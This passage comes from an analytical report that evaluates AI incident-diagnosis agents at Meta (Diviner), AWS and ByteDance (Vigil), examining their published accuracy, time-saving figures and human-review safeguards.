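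Diviner proposes a diagnosis and leaves mitigation to people. Its developers have published more detail about it than Microsoft has about Azure SRE Agent, including separate scores for each kind of failure and a comparison with a plain agent that uses the same model.

### From an alert to a checked diagnosis

In one recurring problem at Meta, a service that runs machine-learning models suddenly rejects more requests and its processes keep crashing. The cause may be a failing upstream service, test traffic, a recent software or configuration change, or requests the service can't handle. The symptoms look the same, but each cause requires different evidence to identify and a different mitigation.

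When an alert arrives, an agent called the Lead works out where the problem is and when it began. Diviner then searches for a workflow, an investigation plan for that class of incident based on the knowledge of the engineers who own the service. A workflow links what Meta calls skills, each of which explains how to run one check, how to read the result and what to do if the check fails.

Diviner also looks for similar past incidents. It stores separate descriptions of each one's circumstances, symptoms, cause and mitigation, so a search on symptoms can find incidents that looked alike but had different causes. This is a sensible precaution, since GPT-4 in Microsoft's study repeated the cause of an earlier incident with nearly the same title. In Diviner, a past incident may suggest a hypothesis or a test, but only evidence from the current incident can support a finding.

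The Lead turns the workflow into a plan and assigns questions to workers, which are agents that run at the same time. Each worker gets its own question, one skill and the tools it needs, and returns an observation with its source and the period it covers. The workers don't share their full transcripts, so one worker's mistakes are less likely to mislead the others.

As results come in, the Lead marks each hypothesis as supported, refuted or unresolved and links it to the observations behind it. For the rejected requests, an invented list might look like this partway through:

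| Hypothesis | What the worker found | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An upstream service is failing | Its errors began two minutes before the rejections | Supported |
| Test traffic overloaded the service | A complete search found no tests in that period | Refuted |
| A new release is faulty | The release reached only regions without the problem | Refuted |
| Some requests have the wrong format | The search timed out | Unresolved |

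"Supported" doesn't mean proven, because two services can fail two minutes apart when both depend on a third. The Lead can add a check for a shared dependency and drop questions that no longer matter.

When the Lead proposes a conclusion, the Review Agent checks the cited evidence and looks for conflicting observations and unfinished tests. It keeps the claims that the record supports and sends the rest back as specific questions. Here, it might ask for another search of the request formats. After a limited number of rounds, or at a deadline, Diviner gives the engineer whatever it has, which may be only a likely subsystem or the next test to run. The Review Agent can misread evidence too, and its developers don't report how often it catches an unsupported claim.

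Mitra, who also worked on Diviner, describes a real incident that Meta's investigation agent handled. He doesn't name the agent, but his description closely matches Diviner. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, a recommendation service was returning errors. The agent found that a configuration change had gone live at 1:17 and that errors had jumped at 1:22. It found no recent code release, no changes to feature switches, and no machine problems. It concluded with "85% confidence" that the configuration change had caused the errors, and it proposed a command to undo the change. The on-call engineer read the evidence and approved the rollback.

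The agent's conclusion depended heavily on the five-minute gap, and its stated confidence of 85% is hard to interpret. Mitra also writes that the agent's first hypothesis is right about 40% of the time. It may well be right more often when the agent's stated confidence is high, but Meta hasn't published how often hypotheses with 85% confidence are correct.

### Why a failed query is not a missing symptom

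An empty search result can mean that there was nothing to find or that the search failed. Suppose database errors are causing an outage, and a worker searches the logs for them, but the log system times out and returns no rows. If the Lead reads this as "no database errors", it will rule out the true cause and spend the rest of the investigation on the wrong ones. Such timeouts are especially likely during a large incident, because the overload that breaks the service may also slow down the log system.

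Diviner's developers enforce the distinction in code, instead of relying on the model to remember it. Every query result gets one of four labels:

| Outcome of the query | How Diviner may use it |
|---|---|
| Data returned | As possible evidence, after checks on its source and scope |
| Valid but empty result | As possible evidence against a hypothesis, only for the target and period searched |
| Invalid request or refused access | Not as evidence; the agent corrects the request or reports the missing permission |
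| Timeout, rate limit or broken tool | Not as evidence; the failure stays on the record |

In Mitra's sample queries, the agent looks back two hours for code releases and six hours for configuration changes. An empty list of releases suggests that no code was released in those two hours, but a faulty release from three hours back could still be the cause.

The labels can't identify every misleading result. In *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a test of language-model agents on recorded cloud failures, an agent could check a connection using the wrong port, see it fail, and mistake its own error for a symptom of the incident. Under Diviner's rules, such a result might count as data, because the query ran and returned a genuine answer.

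Missing data can also be the best clue. A crashed program writes no logs, so if the crash caused the incident, an engineer should expect a search for its errors to return nothing. The agents in *Cloud-OpsBench* sometimes ignored the absence of logs from a component that had failed. Diviner can establish that the search worked, but a model still has to infer why it found nothing.

Even when a failed query is labelled correctly, the evidence is still missing. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a study of how diagnosis agents go wrong, found that some models abandon a source of evidence after a failed or empty query instead of retrying. Diviner leaves the hypothesis unresolved, so the engineer can at least see that evidence is missing. It also limits retries, because agents can send queries fast enough to overload the monitoring systems that engineers need during the same incident.

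### Forty-five exact, sixty useful

After an incident is over, a language model called the Agent Judge compares Diviner's investigation with the cause that responders agreed on in review. Diviner doesn't see the reviewed cause while it is investigating. The judge gives separate scores on three measures:

| Measure | Result | What earns credit | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact cause | 45% of investigations | Identifying the specific mechanism behind the incident | Restating symptoms or naming only the affected component |
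| Useful direction | 60% of investigations | Narrowing the search towards the right subsystem or mechanism | Broad guesses, or ruling things out without current evidence |
| Groundedness | 80% on average | Claims and steps that follow from valid, cited evidence | Unsupported details, contradictions or misuse of failed queries |

The 80% is an average score, so it doesn't mean that four in five reports were free of unsupported claims. Every report could have scored 80%, or a fifth could have scored zero and the rest 100%. A report can also cite real evidence throughout and still give the wrong explanation.

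If every exact diagnosis also counted as a useful direction, 45 of 100 investigations would find the exact cause, 15 would only give a useful direction, and 40 would do neither. Ghosh and colleagues don't report how many of those 40 would give a wrong cause and how many would list the cause as unknown. This matters to on-call engineers because only a wrong cause is likely to mislead them.

Other tests help explain why exact causes are harder to get. In *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026), an agent doing root-cause analysis (RCA) had considered the true cause in 84 to 95% of the cases it got wrong. It chose another explanation that fitted the evidence equally well, such as a service to which the fault had spread. Even when it found the right location, it named the type of failure correctly only 56% of the time with one set of tools and 46% with another. Diviner keeps its full list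 of hypotheses on record, which helps because an engineer could use the rejected ones.

The 45% and 60% figures exclude incidents without a reliable reviewed cause and those where Diviner's record was too thin to inspect. This is reasonable, since an answer can't be graded without knowing the right one. But the number of excluded cases isn't public, and incidents that engineers never fully explained are probably harder for Diviner too. For example, if 60 of 100 investigations had a reliable reviewed cause, and Diviner was right in 45% of those and 20% of the others, its overall rate would be 35%.

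Two experts checked the judge by scoring a sample of investigations on the same criteria, without seeing the judge's scores or which version of the agent had done the work. They resolved their disagreements, and the researchers compared the result with the judge's scores. This is a good design, and Lin and colleagues published no such check for ActionNex. However, the Diviner paper gives neither the sample size nor the level of agreement. Small errors could matter, since a judge that wrongly accepted one in ten incorrect diagnoses would turn a true rate of 39% into 45%.

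Mitra also writes that the agent and a senior on-call engineer, investigating the same incident independently, reach the same top hypothesis about 80% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with his figure of 40% for correct first hypotheses. If the agent is right in 40 of 100 incidents and agrees with the engineer in 80, the two must agree on a wrong answer at least 40 times, and the engineer can be right at most 60 times. That is possible early in an incident, when evidence is thin, but the two figures more likely cover different incidents or different stages of the investigation. Either way, agreement with an engineer is weak evidence that a diagnosis is correct.

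### Where Diviner does well and badly

Diviner's results vary a lot by kind of failure:

| Kind of failure | Exact cause | Useful direction | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, hardware and network | 55% | 65% | 80% |
| Traffic and load | 42% | 65% | 74% |
| Slower performance | 41% | 55% | 61% |
| Shortage of capacity or quota | 40% | 55% | 69% |
| Code releases and defects | 40% | 54% | 67% |
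| Publishing and updating machine-learning models | 38% | 46% | 72% |
| Memory leaks and exhausted resources | 30% | 45% | 66% |
| Experiment rollouts | 25% | 36% | 62% |

Infrastructure is the only category in which Diviner found the exact cause more than 45% of the time, so those incidents raise the overall rate considerably. The rate would probably be lower for a service with few hardware and network failures.

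The groundedness scores by category don't fit the overall average of 80%. Only infrastructure reaches that level, and the other seven categories score 61% to 74%. The eight categories could average 80% only if nearly every incident were an infrastructure failure, but then the exact-cause rate would be close to 55%. The overall figure probably covers a different set of investigations or includes incidents outside these categories. For most kinds of failure, the category scores are a better guide than the 80%.

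Diviner does best when measurements directly show how a failure happened, as they often do when hardware or a network link fails. Failures caused by experiments, in which developers release new features to a fraction of users, are harder to diagnose. Large web companies run experiments constantly, and if 20 of them expanded in the hour before errors began, the timing would fit all 20. To find the cause, an agent needs to know which users were in each experiment and whether those users had more errors. Ghosh and colleagues say that Diviner needs better records of these assignments, and then checks that separate correlation from causation.

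In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026) describes the same weakness from his experience working on reliability at Anthropic. He finds that language models are extremely good at reading logs but still confuse correlation with causation when looking for a root cause.

Diviner's developers blame the low scores partly on missing data. Diagnosing a memory leak requires a history of each machine's resource use, and diagnosing a failure in a machine-learning model requires a record linking a particular version of the model to the problem. The developers may be right, but better data would also help engineers, so it wouldn't necessarily improve Diviner relative to an engineer working alone.

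An engineer rarely knows at the start which kind of failure she has, so she can't trust Diviner on hardware and ignore it on experiments.

### Half the time, but most of the work

Meta has published several comparisons of incidents with and without Diviner. Mitigation time in these comparisons runs from detection to mitigation, so it includes time spent waiting for people and carrying out the repair.

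| What Meta compared | Difference with Diviner |
|---|---|
| Mitigation time, teams with their own procedures encoded in Diviner | About 52% lower (95% interval 45.7 to 57.9%) |
| Mitigation time, teams without their own procedures | About 0 to 10% lower |
| Mitigation time, median across a fixed population of incidents | About two-thirds lower |
| Engineers' effort before mitigation | About 15% lower (95% interval 11.0 to 18.1%) |

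Mitra separately reports that the median fell 60%, from about 9.5 hours to 3.8, after a year of work on the agent. He doesn't explain how he chose the incidents.

Diviner produces its first useful hypothesis, with at least medium confidence, a median of 7 minutes after accepting an alert, and within 13.7 minutes in 95% of cases. These figures come from about 100 recent incidents, presumably only those in which it produced a useful hypothesis. Its final conclusion takes a median of about 15 minutes. None of these times include the time an engineer needs to read and check the report. Mitra points out that a correct diagnosis that arrives in 10 minutes but takes 20 to verify may save no time.

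Meta also launches Diviner on new alerts, before a problem is serious enough to open an incident for an engineer. In matched incidents, these early runs finished before the ordinary runs 95% of the time, usually by about half an hour. In 40% of cases, the early result was ready before the ordinary investigation had started. Ghosh and colleagues note that these figures measure when the output was available, so they don't show that engineers read it sooner. Early alerts are also noisier, and every false alarm adds queries to Meta's monitoring systems.

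Even a head start may not be enough when a failure spreads within minutes. In December 2024, a configuration change at Meta caused routing errors in every region. Within minutes, the programs that exchange network routes were crashing, and undoing the change could no longer restore the service. Mitra argues that an agent would have linked the errors to the change in under a minute, early enough for a targeted rollback. Nobody has tested this claim, and Diviner's measured median time is 7 minutes. An engineer would also have needed time to approve the rollback.

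#### Why the comparison can't establish cause

Meta didn't assign Diviner to incidents at random, so the selection problem described earlier applies. The narrow interval around 52% reflects only chance variation and doesn't account for this problem. The developers warn that differences in adoption, the mix of incidents, staffing or the quality of monitoring could explain part of the result.

The small difference for teams without their own procedures is some evidence in Diviner's favour. If engineers everywhere tended to use Diviner on quick incidents, those teams should also show a large reduction. The developers think the encoded procedures explain the larger reductions in other teams, which is plausible because a procedure directs the agent to where an expert would look. As with runbooks, though, the incidents that fit a procedure are probably familiar, and the teams may have improved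 their monitoring at the same time.

Meta was changing quickly in 2026, which makes comparisons over time harder to interpret. Paul (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, reports that the company laid off 10% of its employees in May. Meta told her that its restructuring had moved thousands of others to new teams. TechSpot, relaying the same Reuters investigation, cites internal posts saying that major technical and security incidents were up 40% from the previous year and that the time employees spent responding to them was up 70%. Meta declined to comment on those figures.

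If the 70% is a total, the average incident took about 21% more staff time than a year earlier. This is consistent with the Diviner results, since Diviner covers only part of Meta and may have kept the increase from being larger. Ghosh and colleagues omit calendar dates, so people outside Meta can't tell whether their comparison spans these changes.

#### What a 52% cut beside a 15% cut may mean

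Mitigation time fell much more than engineers' effort did. Suppose an average incident lasts 10 hours and takes 6 hours of engineers' work. With both reductions, the savings would look like this:

| | Without Diviner | With Diviner | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection to mitigation | 10 hours | 4.8 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Engineers' work | 6 hours | 5.1 hours | 0.9 hours |

The engineers' work fell by less than an hour, so that reduction can't account for most of the 5.2 hours saved. Much of the time saved was probably waiting. In the model-serving incidents, the first responder established which services had the problem, an expert on the serving system joined, and other experts followed as the evidence pointed to their systems. Diviner can run many of these checks at once, before all the experts have arrived, and may show sooner which team to call, so it could shorten an incident a lot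 without saving anyone much work.

A less favourable explanation is that the incidents with Diviner would have got more attention anyway. An engineer who starts Diviner is already looking at the incident, while a neglected ticket can stay open for hours without anyone working on it. If more of the neglected tickets were in the group without Diviner, the comparison would show a large difference in time and a small one in effort even if Diviner did nothing. Automatic launches weaken this explanation because they don't depend on an engineer's attention, but Meta hasn't published separate results for them.

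The 15% reduction in effort is more relevant to an on-call engineer than the shorter outage, which users of Meta's products care about. If she spends 20 hours a week on work before mitigation, Diviner would save her about three. The effort measure doesn't include the work her team does to write and maintain the procedures.

### The same model with and without Diviner

Who chose to use the tool does not affect Meta's controlled comparison, because every version of the agent investigated the same past incidents. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude model each incident once with its ordinary capabilities and once inside Diviner, with Diviner's workflows, past incidents, workers and evidence rules. They withheld the engineers' discussion and the reviewed cause from the model. Where they could, they supplied what the tools had returned at the time of the incident.

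They also ran Diviner on Codex, an OpenAI agent platform that shares its name with an older model in Microsoft's GPT-3 study, and tested a version configured as in live use. The scores for plain Claude below follow from the published differences:

| Version | Exact cause | Useful direction | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Claude | About 19 | About 39 | About 68 |
| Diviner with Claude | 30 | 44 | 65 |
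| Diviner with Codex | 31 | 47 | 74 |
| Live configuration | 35 | 48 | 79 |

With Claude, Diviner scored 11 points higher on exact cause (95% interval 3 to 20). The 5-point gain in direction and the 3-point loss in groundedness could both be due to chance. Diviner's own running time also fell by 52% on average (interval 44 to 58%), which matches the 52% cut in mitigation time only by coincidence.

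The scores in this comparison are averages on a scale, while the 45% in live use is the share of incidents that passed a threshold. A score of 30 could mean full marks on 30 incidents out of 100 or half marks on 60, so a gain of 11 points doesn't necessarily mean that Diviner solved 11 more incidents per hundred. The past incidents may also have been harder, or some of their data may have expired, so the gap between 35 and 45 doesn't show that Diviner performs better on live incidents.

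The groundedness result is surprising, because Diviner's evidence rules and Review Agent exist largely to improve it. One possible reason is that a replay of saved answers can't reproduce live timeouts and access problems, so the test would have missed some of the benefit of Diviner's rule about failed queries. Another is that groundedness covers every step of an investigation, and Diviner may take more steps that can go wrong. The score also rose by 9 points when the researchers moved Diviner from Claude to Codex, so the underlying platform seems to matter.

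The comparison tested Diviner as a whole, so it can't show whether the improvement came from the encoded procedures, the parallel workers or something else. That matters to another company deciding what to copy, since writing procedures takes far more staff time than installing an agent. The test also involved no engineers, so it didn't measure whether additional exact diagnoses lead to faster mitigation.

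### Who may change the service, and who may change Diviner

Diviner can't carry out a mitigation, so the responder decides whether to act and what to do. Its developers remove known tools for changing systems before a worker starts, and the underlying services check whether the agent has permission for each request. Both safeguards are necessary because some of the connected tools aren't read-only. These limits are stricter than those in Azure SRE Agent's autonomous mode.

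In June 2026, Mitra wrote that Meta was beginning to let its agent carry out reversible actions, such as undoing a configuration change or moving traffic, during business hours and under supervision. Ghosh and colleagues, however, describe Diviner as purely advisory. Their paper may cover only the part that investigates, with another system carrying out the actions, but neither account explains how the two are related.

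Diviner can also propose changes to its own procedures. Its developers group investigations that failed in similar ways, and an automated process drafts a correction, such as a missing check or a better order of steps. The draft must first pass a software check that it is valid and has an owner. Diviner then replays past incidents with the old and new versions, using the same saved information, to see whether the new version improves the targeted cases without making others worse. Finally, the engineer who owns the procedure reads the changes and replay results and approves, revises or rejects the draft. Meta can withdraw an approved version later.

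The process has run more than 100 times and proposed about 30 new skills. Owners accepted 90% of the proposals that reached them, all of which had already passed the automatic checks and the replay. The figure therefore doesn't measure the acceptance rate for all drafted procedures or for Diviner's diagnoses. For example, if 20 of 30 drafts had reached the owners and they had accepted 18, the published rate would be 90%, but only 60% of the drafts would have been accepted.

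Owners' approval also doesn't show that a new procedure works. Scores for updated skills rose by 20 to 40%, and the overall score for useful direction rose by about 5%, but few incidents had occurred since the changes. Meta also picks skills to update because they have recently done badly, so some improvement was likely anyway, as with the teams that adopted DrP. Ghosh and colleagues say they still need to compare old and new versions on later incidents that weren't used to write the update.

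They don't give an acceptance rate for the diagnoses themselves. Mitra writes that adoption was "transformed" once the agent had to link every conclusion to a specific query or stay silent, but he doesn't say how many engineers used it before or after.

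## Amazon Web Services: eight engineers and a runbook assistant

Diviner relies on procedures that engineers write and keep current. According to *FixItFlow* (2026), a paper on generating troubleshooting guides automatically, improving such guides at scale takes a lot of labour. A small team at Amazon Web Services (AWS) had a language model use the team's runbooks to advise on open tickets, and later had it suggest improvements to the runbooks as well.

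*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes 17 weeks of live use by eight on-call engineers who ran an online data reporting service. The assistant handled 232 tickets, 203 created by monitors and 29 by customers. There were probably fewer incidents than tickets, because one incident could set off several alarms and nobody removed the duplicates.

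The study is small, but D'Antonio and Xie published the assistant's instructions and each week's ticket counts, days open and runbook changes. The results recalculated from these figures are less favourable than their conclusions.

### What the assistant posted

Each new ticket started the assistant, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. It had to search the runbooks and design documents first, and could then look at earlier ticket responses, logs and measurements. For an alarm from Glue, an AWS data-processing service, its instructions were to find the failed job's name and fetch that job's logs.

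It then posted a comment on the ticket in a fixed layout. The comment listed the assistant's steps and their results, a root cause with high, medium or low confidence, the supporting evidence and the recommended actions. It also explained how to check that the problem was over, and linked to the runbook and similar past tickets.

The median time to the first comment was 36 seconds, and 95% of comments appeared within 65 seconds. The average cost was 1.2 cents per incident. The median includes useless comments, so it isn't comparable with Diviner's time to a useful hypothesis.

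D'Antonio and Xie didn't measure how often the posted cause was right or how often engineers followed the recommended actions, and they didn't ask engineers to rate the diagnoses. They also didn't check whether causes marked "high confidence" were right more often than the others, so an engineer had no basis for deciding how far to trust the label.

The assistant had stricter rules for customers' questions than for alarms. It could answer a customer only when its confidence was high, and otherwise had to hand the ticket to an on-call engineer and suggest where to look. For an alarm, the layout called for a root cause even at low confidence. This is reasonable if engineers read the confidence label, since a weak hypothesis may still help them. But customers also commented on these tickets, so a confident wrong answer could presumably have reached a customer before any engineer read it.

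### Whether tickets closed faster

One of the study's two questions was whether the assistant would reduce the mean time to resolve (MTTR). D'Antonio and Xie noticed that MTTR trended downward after the third week and write that "Incidents were resolved faster, as evidenced by the reduction in MTTR".

The study had two phases. In phase one, which lasted eight weeks, the assistant only advised on open tickets. In phase two, which lasted nine, it also suggested runbook edits after a ticket closed. Adding up the weekly figures gives these averages:

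| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm tickets | 286 days over 68 tickets, mean 4.2 | 631 days over 135 tickets, mean 4.7 |
| Customer tickets | 70 days over 9 tickets, mean 7.8 | 191 days over 20 tickets, mean 9.6 |
| All tickets | 356 days over 77 tickets, mean 4.6 | 822 days over 155 tickets, mean 5.3 |

Both kinds of ticket stayed open longer in phase two. The downward trend that D'Antonio and Xie describe did occur in phase one, but it didn't last:

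| Period | Alarm tickets | Mean days open |
|---|---|---|
| Phase one, weeks 1 to 3 | 23 | 8.3 |
| Phase one, weeks 4 to 8 | 45 | 2.1 |
| Phase two, weeks 1 to 6 | 89 | 3.2 |
| Phase two, weeks 7 to 9 | 46 | 7.5 |

The trend for alarm tickets starts from phase one's worst week, when 11 tickets stayed open an average of 12.9 days, so almost any later week would have looked like an improvement. The weekly average for customer tickets fell steadily from 14 days to 5, but only nine came in during the phase, and three of the five weekly averages are each based on a single ticket.

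The on-call rotation could also have produced a trend. The eight engineers took turns, a week at a time, so each week's average also reflects who was on duty. It is unclear whether every ticket had closed when D'Antonio and Xie took their figures. If some were still open, the most recent weeks would look too good, because a ticket from week 8 could have been open for only a few days.

The longer times in phase two don't show that the assistant made things worse, either. If one alarm ticket in phase one had stayed open 32 days longer, the two phases would have had the same average for alarms. The team also received 17 tickets a week in phase two, compared with fewer than 10 in phase one, and busier engineers may take longer to close each ticket.

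Averages like these are generally too unstable to show whether a new tool works. In the Google report *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič used simulations and statistical analysis to examine mean time to recovery and mean time to mitigation, and found both poorly suited to making decisions about incidents or analyzing trends in them. D'Antonio and Xie acknowledge that an uncontrolled study would have to run much longer to measure the assistant's effect, and that many outside factors influence the time to resolve.

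The bigger obstacle is that the study has no control group. The assistant worked on every ticket in both phases, and D'Antonio and Xie don't report how long tickets stayed open before it was introduced. Comparing the phases can only show the effect of what changed between them, such as the suggested edits, a redesign of the assistant's tools and the engineers' growing experience with it. The comparison can't answer the original question of whether having an assistant is better than having none.

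#### Time to diagnosis

D'Antonio and Xie write that they wanted to measure the mean time to diagnosis, but their ticketing system didn't record it. Time to diagnosis would have been a much better test of a tool that mainly gathers information and suggests causes. The published times are in days, rounded down, so saving half an hour on a ticket that stays open for four days would rarely change them.

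Investigation time and resolution time can improve by quite different amounts, as they did with DevOps Agent, a newer incident agent that AWS sells. On its page of customer accounts for the product, AWS reports early results from nine teams at Amazon Ads in April and May 2026. Investigation time fell by 58%, but mean time to resolution improved by only 33%. If faster investigation accounted for the whole improvement, investigation must have taken about 57% of the original resolution time. Amazon chose these figures about its own product and doesn't explain how it made the comparison. They also aren't evidence about D'Antonio and Xie's assistant.

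### Fewer runbook changes, not more

In phase two, the assistant reviewed a ticket again when it closed. It compared its first comment with what engineers had done, searched the runbooks for the missing steps and posted suggested runbook edits on the ticket. In an example from its instructions, an engineer finds that corrupted metadata caused a data import to fail and recreates the metadata from the command line. The runbook for failed imports doesn't mention this procedure, so the assistant should suggest adding it, with a quotation from the ticket as evidence.

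D'Antonio and Xie assume that any difference between the assistant's assessment and the engineer's solution means the documentation has a gap. Sometimes it does, but the assistant may instead have missed or misread a page that already covered the problem, in which case a new page would be a duplicate.

Engineers had to turn a suggestion into an edit themselves. The team kept its runbooks as text files in a repository, where colleagues review each change, so D'Antonio and Xie could count the changes:

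| | Phase one, without suggested edits | Phase two, with suggested edits |
|---|---|---|
| Runbook changes | 28 | 21 |
| Changes per 100 tickets | 36 | 14 |
| Words added between first and last week | 14,270 | 5,966 |

D'Antonio and Xie write that engineers created 28 changes during the 17-week study, but their weekly tables show 28 in phase one and 49 in total. The claim of 28 for the full study and a remark that the assistant ran for eight weeks may be left over from a draft written after phase one.

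The correct total matters because all 28 changes in phase one came before the assistant had suggested any edits. After it began suggesting them, engineers changed the runbooks less often, both per week and per ticket. D'Antonio and Xie nevertheless credit the assistant with "dramatically lowering the barrier to documentation upkeep". The suggestions may have made each edit easier, but the counts provide no evidence that engineers made more of them.

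The decline may have occurred because engineers filled the most obvious gaps in phase one, when they knew that a new assistant would be reading the pages. They also had twice as many tickets in phase two, and D'Antonio and Xie point out that its busiest weeks had few changes per ticket. Some quiet weeks had few changes too, though. D'Antonio and Xie conclude that suggestions can't replace a policy that requires or rewards runbook updates.

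#### "Most suggestions were accepted"

D'Antonio and Xie write that "most suggestions were accepted", but they don't give an acceptance rate or the number of suggestions the assistant made. The remark is about runbook edits, so it isn't evidence of whether engineers accepted the diagnoses posted on open tickets.

Engineers made 21 changes in phase two. If each change carried out one suggestion and engineers accepted "most" suggestions, the assistant made at most 41, so it found something to improve in no more than about a quarter of the 155 tickets. That is possible, but engineers may also have combined several suggestions in one change, or approved a suggestion and never made the edit. Some of the 21 changes may have had nothing to do with the assistant.

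#### Whether the runbooks became more specific

The study's other question was whether suggested edits would make the runbooks more specific, because engineers had complained that they were too vague. D'Antonio and Xie measured this with TF-IDF, which scores a word highly on a page if it occurs often there and on few other pages:

score on a page = (word's count ÷ count of the page's most frequent word) × (1 + log(1 + (N + 1) / (n + 1)))

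N is the number of pages and n is the number that contain the word. The average score fell slightly, from 0.579 to 0.576 in phase one and to 0.569 in phase two. Taken at face value, this drop means the runbooks became a little vaguer.

The measure doesn't really capture vagueness, because D'Antonio and Xie added up each word's scores across all 73 pages. A word on only one page can score at most 4.6, while a word on every page can reach 124. In the last week of phase one, "data" scored 50.09 and the name of one database column scored 0.0082, although the column name would be far more useful to an engineer looking for a fault. D'Antonio and Xie are reluctant to draw conclusions from the result.

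### A loosely related runbook and a missing log

D'Antonio and Xie describe two misleading suggestions, and in both the assistant applied advice outside the situation it was meant for.

In one incident, the cause was a rogue internal software library that no runbook covered. The assistant found a loosely related runbook on "dependency issues", which didn't help much. The on-call engineer solved the incident by intuition and wrote a new runbook afterwards. D'Antonio and Xie say that a few incidents had entirely new root causes, and that the assistant then offered little besides generic advice. They don't report how many such incidents there were or how much time engineers spent on the irrelevant suggestions.

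The assistant's search settings may have contributed. It retrieved five passages for each ticket, balancing relevance against variety. D'Antonio and Xie set this balance to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which strongly favours variety in the usual form of the method. That helps when several runbooks contain the same information, but it also makes the search more likely to return loosely related pages. The risk is greater for an assistant that has to start from the runbooks, because it begins with the five passages whether or not any of them fits the ticket.

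In the other mistake, the assistant recommended adding a runbook step to check a log file that didn't exist in that system, apparently because it had generalised from another service's runbook. A reviewer noticed and discarded the suggestion. Otherwise, an engineer might have looked for the file during an incident and wondered whether its absence was a symptom.

D'Antonio and Xie write that human review kept all incorrect information out of the documentation, but they can only know about the errors that reviewers noticed. It is easy to check whether a log file exists, but much harder to spot a step that runs without errors and proves nothing. Such a step could stay in a runbook for years.

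### Review, and an assistant that reads its own advice

Before the study began, engineers received a short training on how to read the assistant's output, and the team told them that they would still make the decisions. The tools D'Antonio and Xie describe could only search and read, so an engineer had to carry out any mitigation. No one reviewed the assistant's comment before it appeared on a ticket.

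Runbook edits had to pass peer review. Engineers at Meta similarly approve Diviner's new procedures, but Diviner also replays past incidents, which the AWS process did not do. The team limited reviews to one per incident. D'Antonio and Xie warn that engineers might start to ignore reviews if there were too many, and recommend combining small edits into a weekly batch.

They also advise other teams not to let an assistant read its own feedback directly. If it can read its earlier mistakes, they write, it "will convince itself to suggest bad solutions". They don't describe the experience behind this advice, but the assistant's core tools included a store of previous ticket responses.

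Research on other kinds of agent supports the advice. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) explain how an error can persist after the rule that contained it is deleted. An agent follows a faulty rule, the record of its actions reflects the error, and the agent then derives a new rule from that record. They tested three models on household, shopping and science tasks in simulated environments. Adding stored rules to an agent's records of past attempts lowered its success rate in seven of nine comparisons. Their evidence that errors persist in this way is weaker because it consists of associations.

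In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 355 cases in which an agent solved a task in all three attempts without stored lessons, then failed it with them. A language model acting as judge traced 184 of these failures (52%) to a lesson that the agent had followed. The lesson was wrong in 70 cases, and in 41 it was valid but didn't apply to the task, as happened with the "dependency issues" runbook. These tasks were also simulated, and lessons usually helped more than they hurt.

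Another AWS team had this problem on live tickets. Somarouthu's *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* describes an agent that investigates alarms for Kiro, AWS's coding tool. When a session was interrupted, the system sometimes saved raw ticket comments as lessons, and later sessions used them as operational guidance. The team now checks the format of each lesson before saving it and deletes bad ones every night. Separately, one outdated line in a reference document caused errors in several tickets before a person noticed. The agent may draft new procedures for engineers to review, but only people may resolve a ticket or change its severity.

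Blocking direct access doesn't fully solve the problem. Once an engineer approves an edit, the assistant's suggestion becomes part of the runbook, which the assistant must read first on the next ticket. Nothing marks the text as the assistant's own, and it carries the authority of the team's official procedure. Only peer review keeps the assistant from repeating its own mistakes, and the reviewer may be in a hurry to get back to the ticket queue.

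Lee and colleagues found that it helps to link each lesson to the record it came from. Agents that could check the original record failed 4.5% of the tasks they normally solved without lessons, compared with 6.5% for agents that had the same lessons without the records. The AWS team's alarm pages already had something similar, an annotated history of important related tickets. An engineer who doubts a step can look up the incident that led to it, and an assistant with access to past tickets could do the same.

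D'Antonio and Xie's assistant could suggest additions to the runbooks but had no way to find obsolete instructions, and D'Antonio and Xie haven't tested what happens over months or years. The runbooks grew by a third during the study, from 61,392 words to 81,858, while the search still returned only five passages per ticket. Some engineers suggested having the assistant regularly compare the runbooks with how the service behaves.

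## ByteDance, Adobe and other operators

The AWS assistant advised one team on 232 tickets. ByteDance, Lenovo and Adobe have published results from live use on more than 232 tickets or alerts, and Huawei has used past incidents to test a tool that it also runs live. All four companies describe their tools in detail but say much less about what engineers did with the suggestions.

### Vigil, which answers without being asked

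ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, runs a public cloud called Volcano Engine. When customers open a support chat, an automated assistant answers first and leaves once a support analyst takes over. *Help Without Being Asked* (Liu, He and Zhang, 2026) describes Vigil, an agent that then joins the chat and answers customers' questions without anyone calling on it.

When the customer writes a message, a language model decides whether it contains a question that Vigil should answer. If so, Vigil rewrites the question to make sense outside the conversation, searches the documentation and past chats, and posts a card with an answer, links to its sources and an "Accept" button. For some problems it also fetches logs and alerts. The answer has to arrive before the analyst writes their own, so the developers ruled out long chains of reasoning and tool use.

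Vigil went live in March 2025 and covered all of Volcano Engine's support chats by June. By mid-January 2026 it had handled 131,433 chats and produced 136,234 answers. In 40.5% of one month's 22,594 chats, it answered at least one question after the analyst had joined. Liu and colleagues call this valuable assistance, but they counted answers regardless of correctness.

Another language model judged 59.1% of Vigil's answers correct in a sample of 300 chats without sensitive data. Vigil's underlying model scored 15.4% without the knowledge that Vigil had collected from earlier chats. If 59.1% held for the whole deployment, customers and analysts would have seen about 55,700 wrong answers. The true number may be lower, because the judge may have counted refusals to answer as failures. The evidence for this is that the published scores for all seven models in the test fit a total of 298 questions,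 so the judge probably marked every model on the same questions.

The score also covers much more than incidents. Vigil answers questions about product features and settings, and Liu and colleagues say that emergencies are infrequent. The score is therefore not comparable with the accuracy of a diagnosis agent such as Diviner.

Vigil seems useful when many customers have the same problem. In June 2025 a host machine failed, and the system that should have moved customers' services elsewhere didn't work. Vigil had no answer for the first customer who complained. Engineers worked around the failure by moving the service to a reserved machine by hand. Vigil extracted the workaround from the chat and a linked document, and later that day gave it to a second customer before an analyst stepped in.

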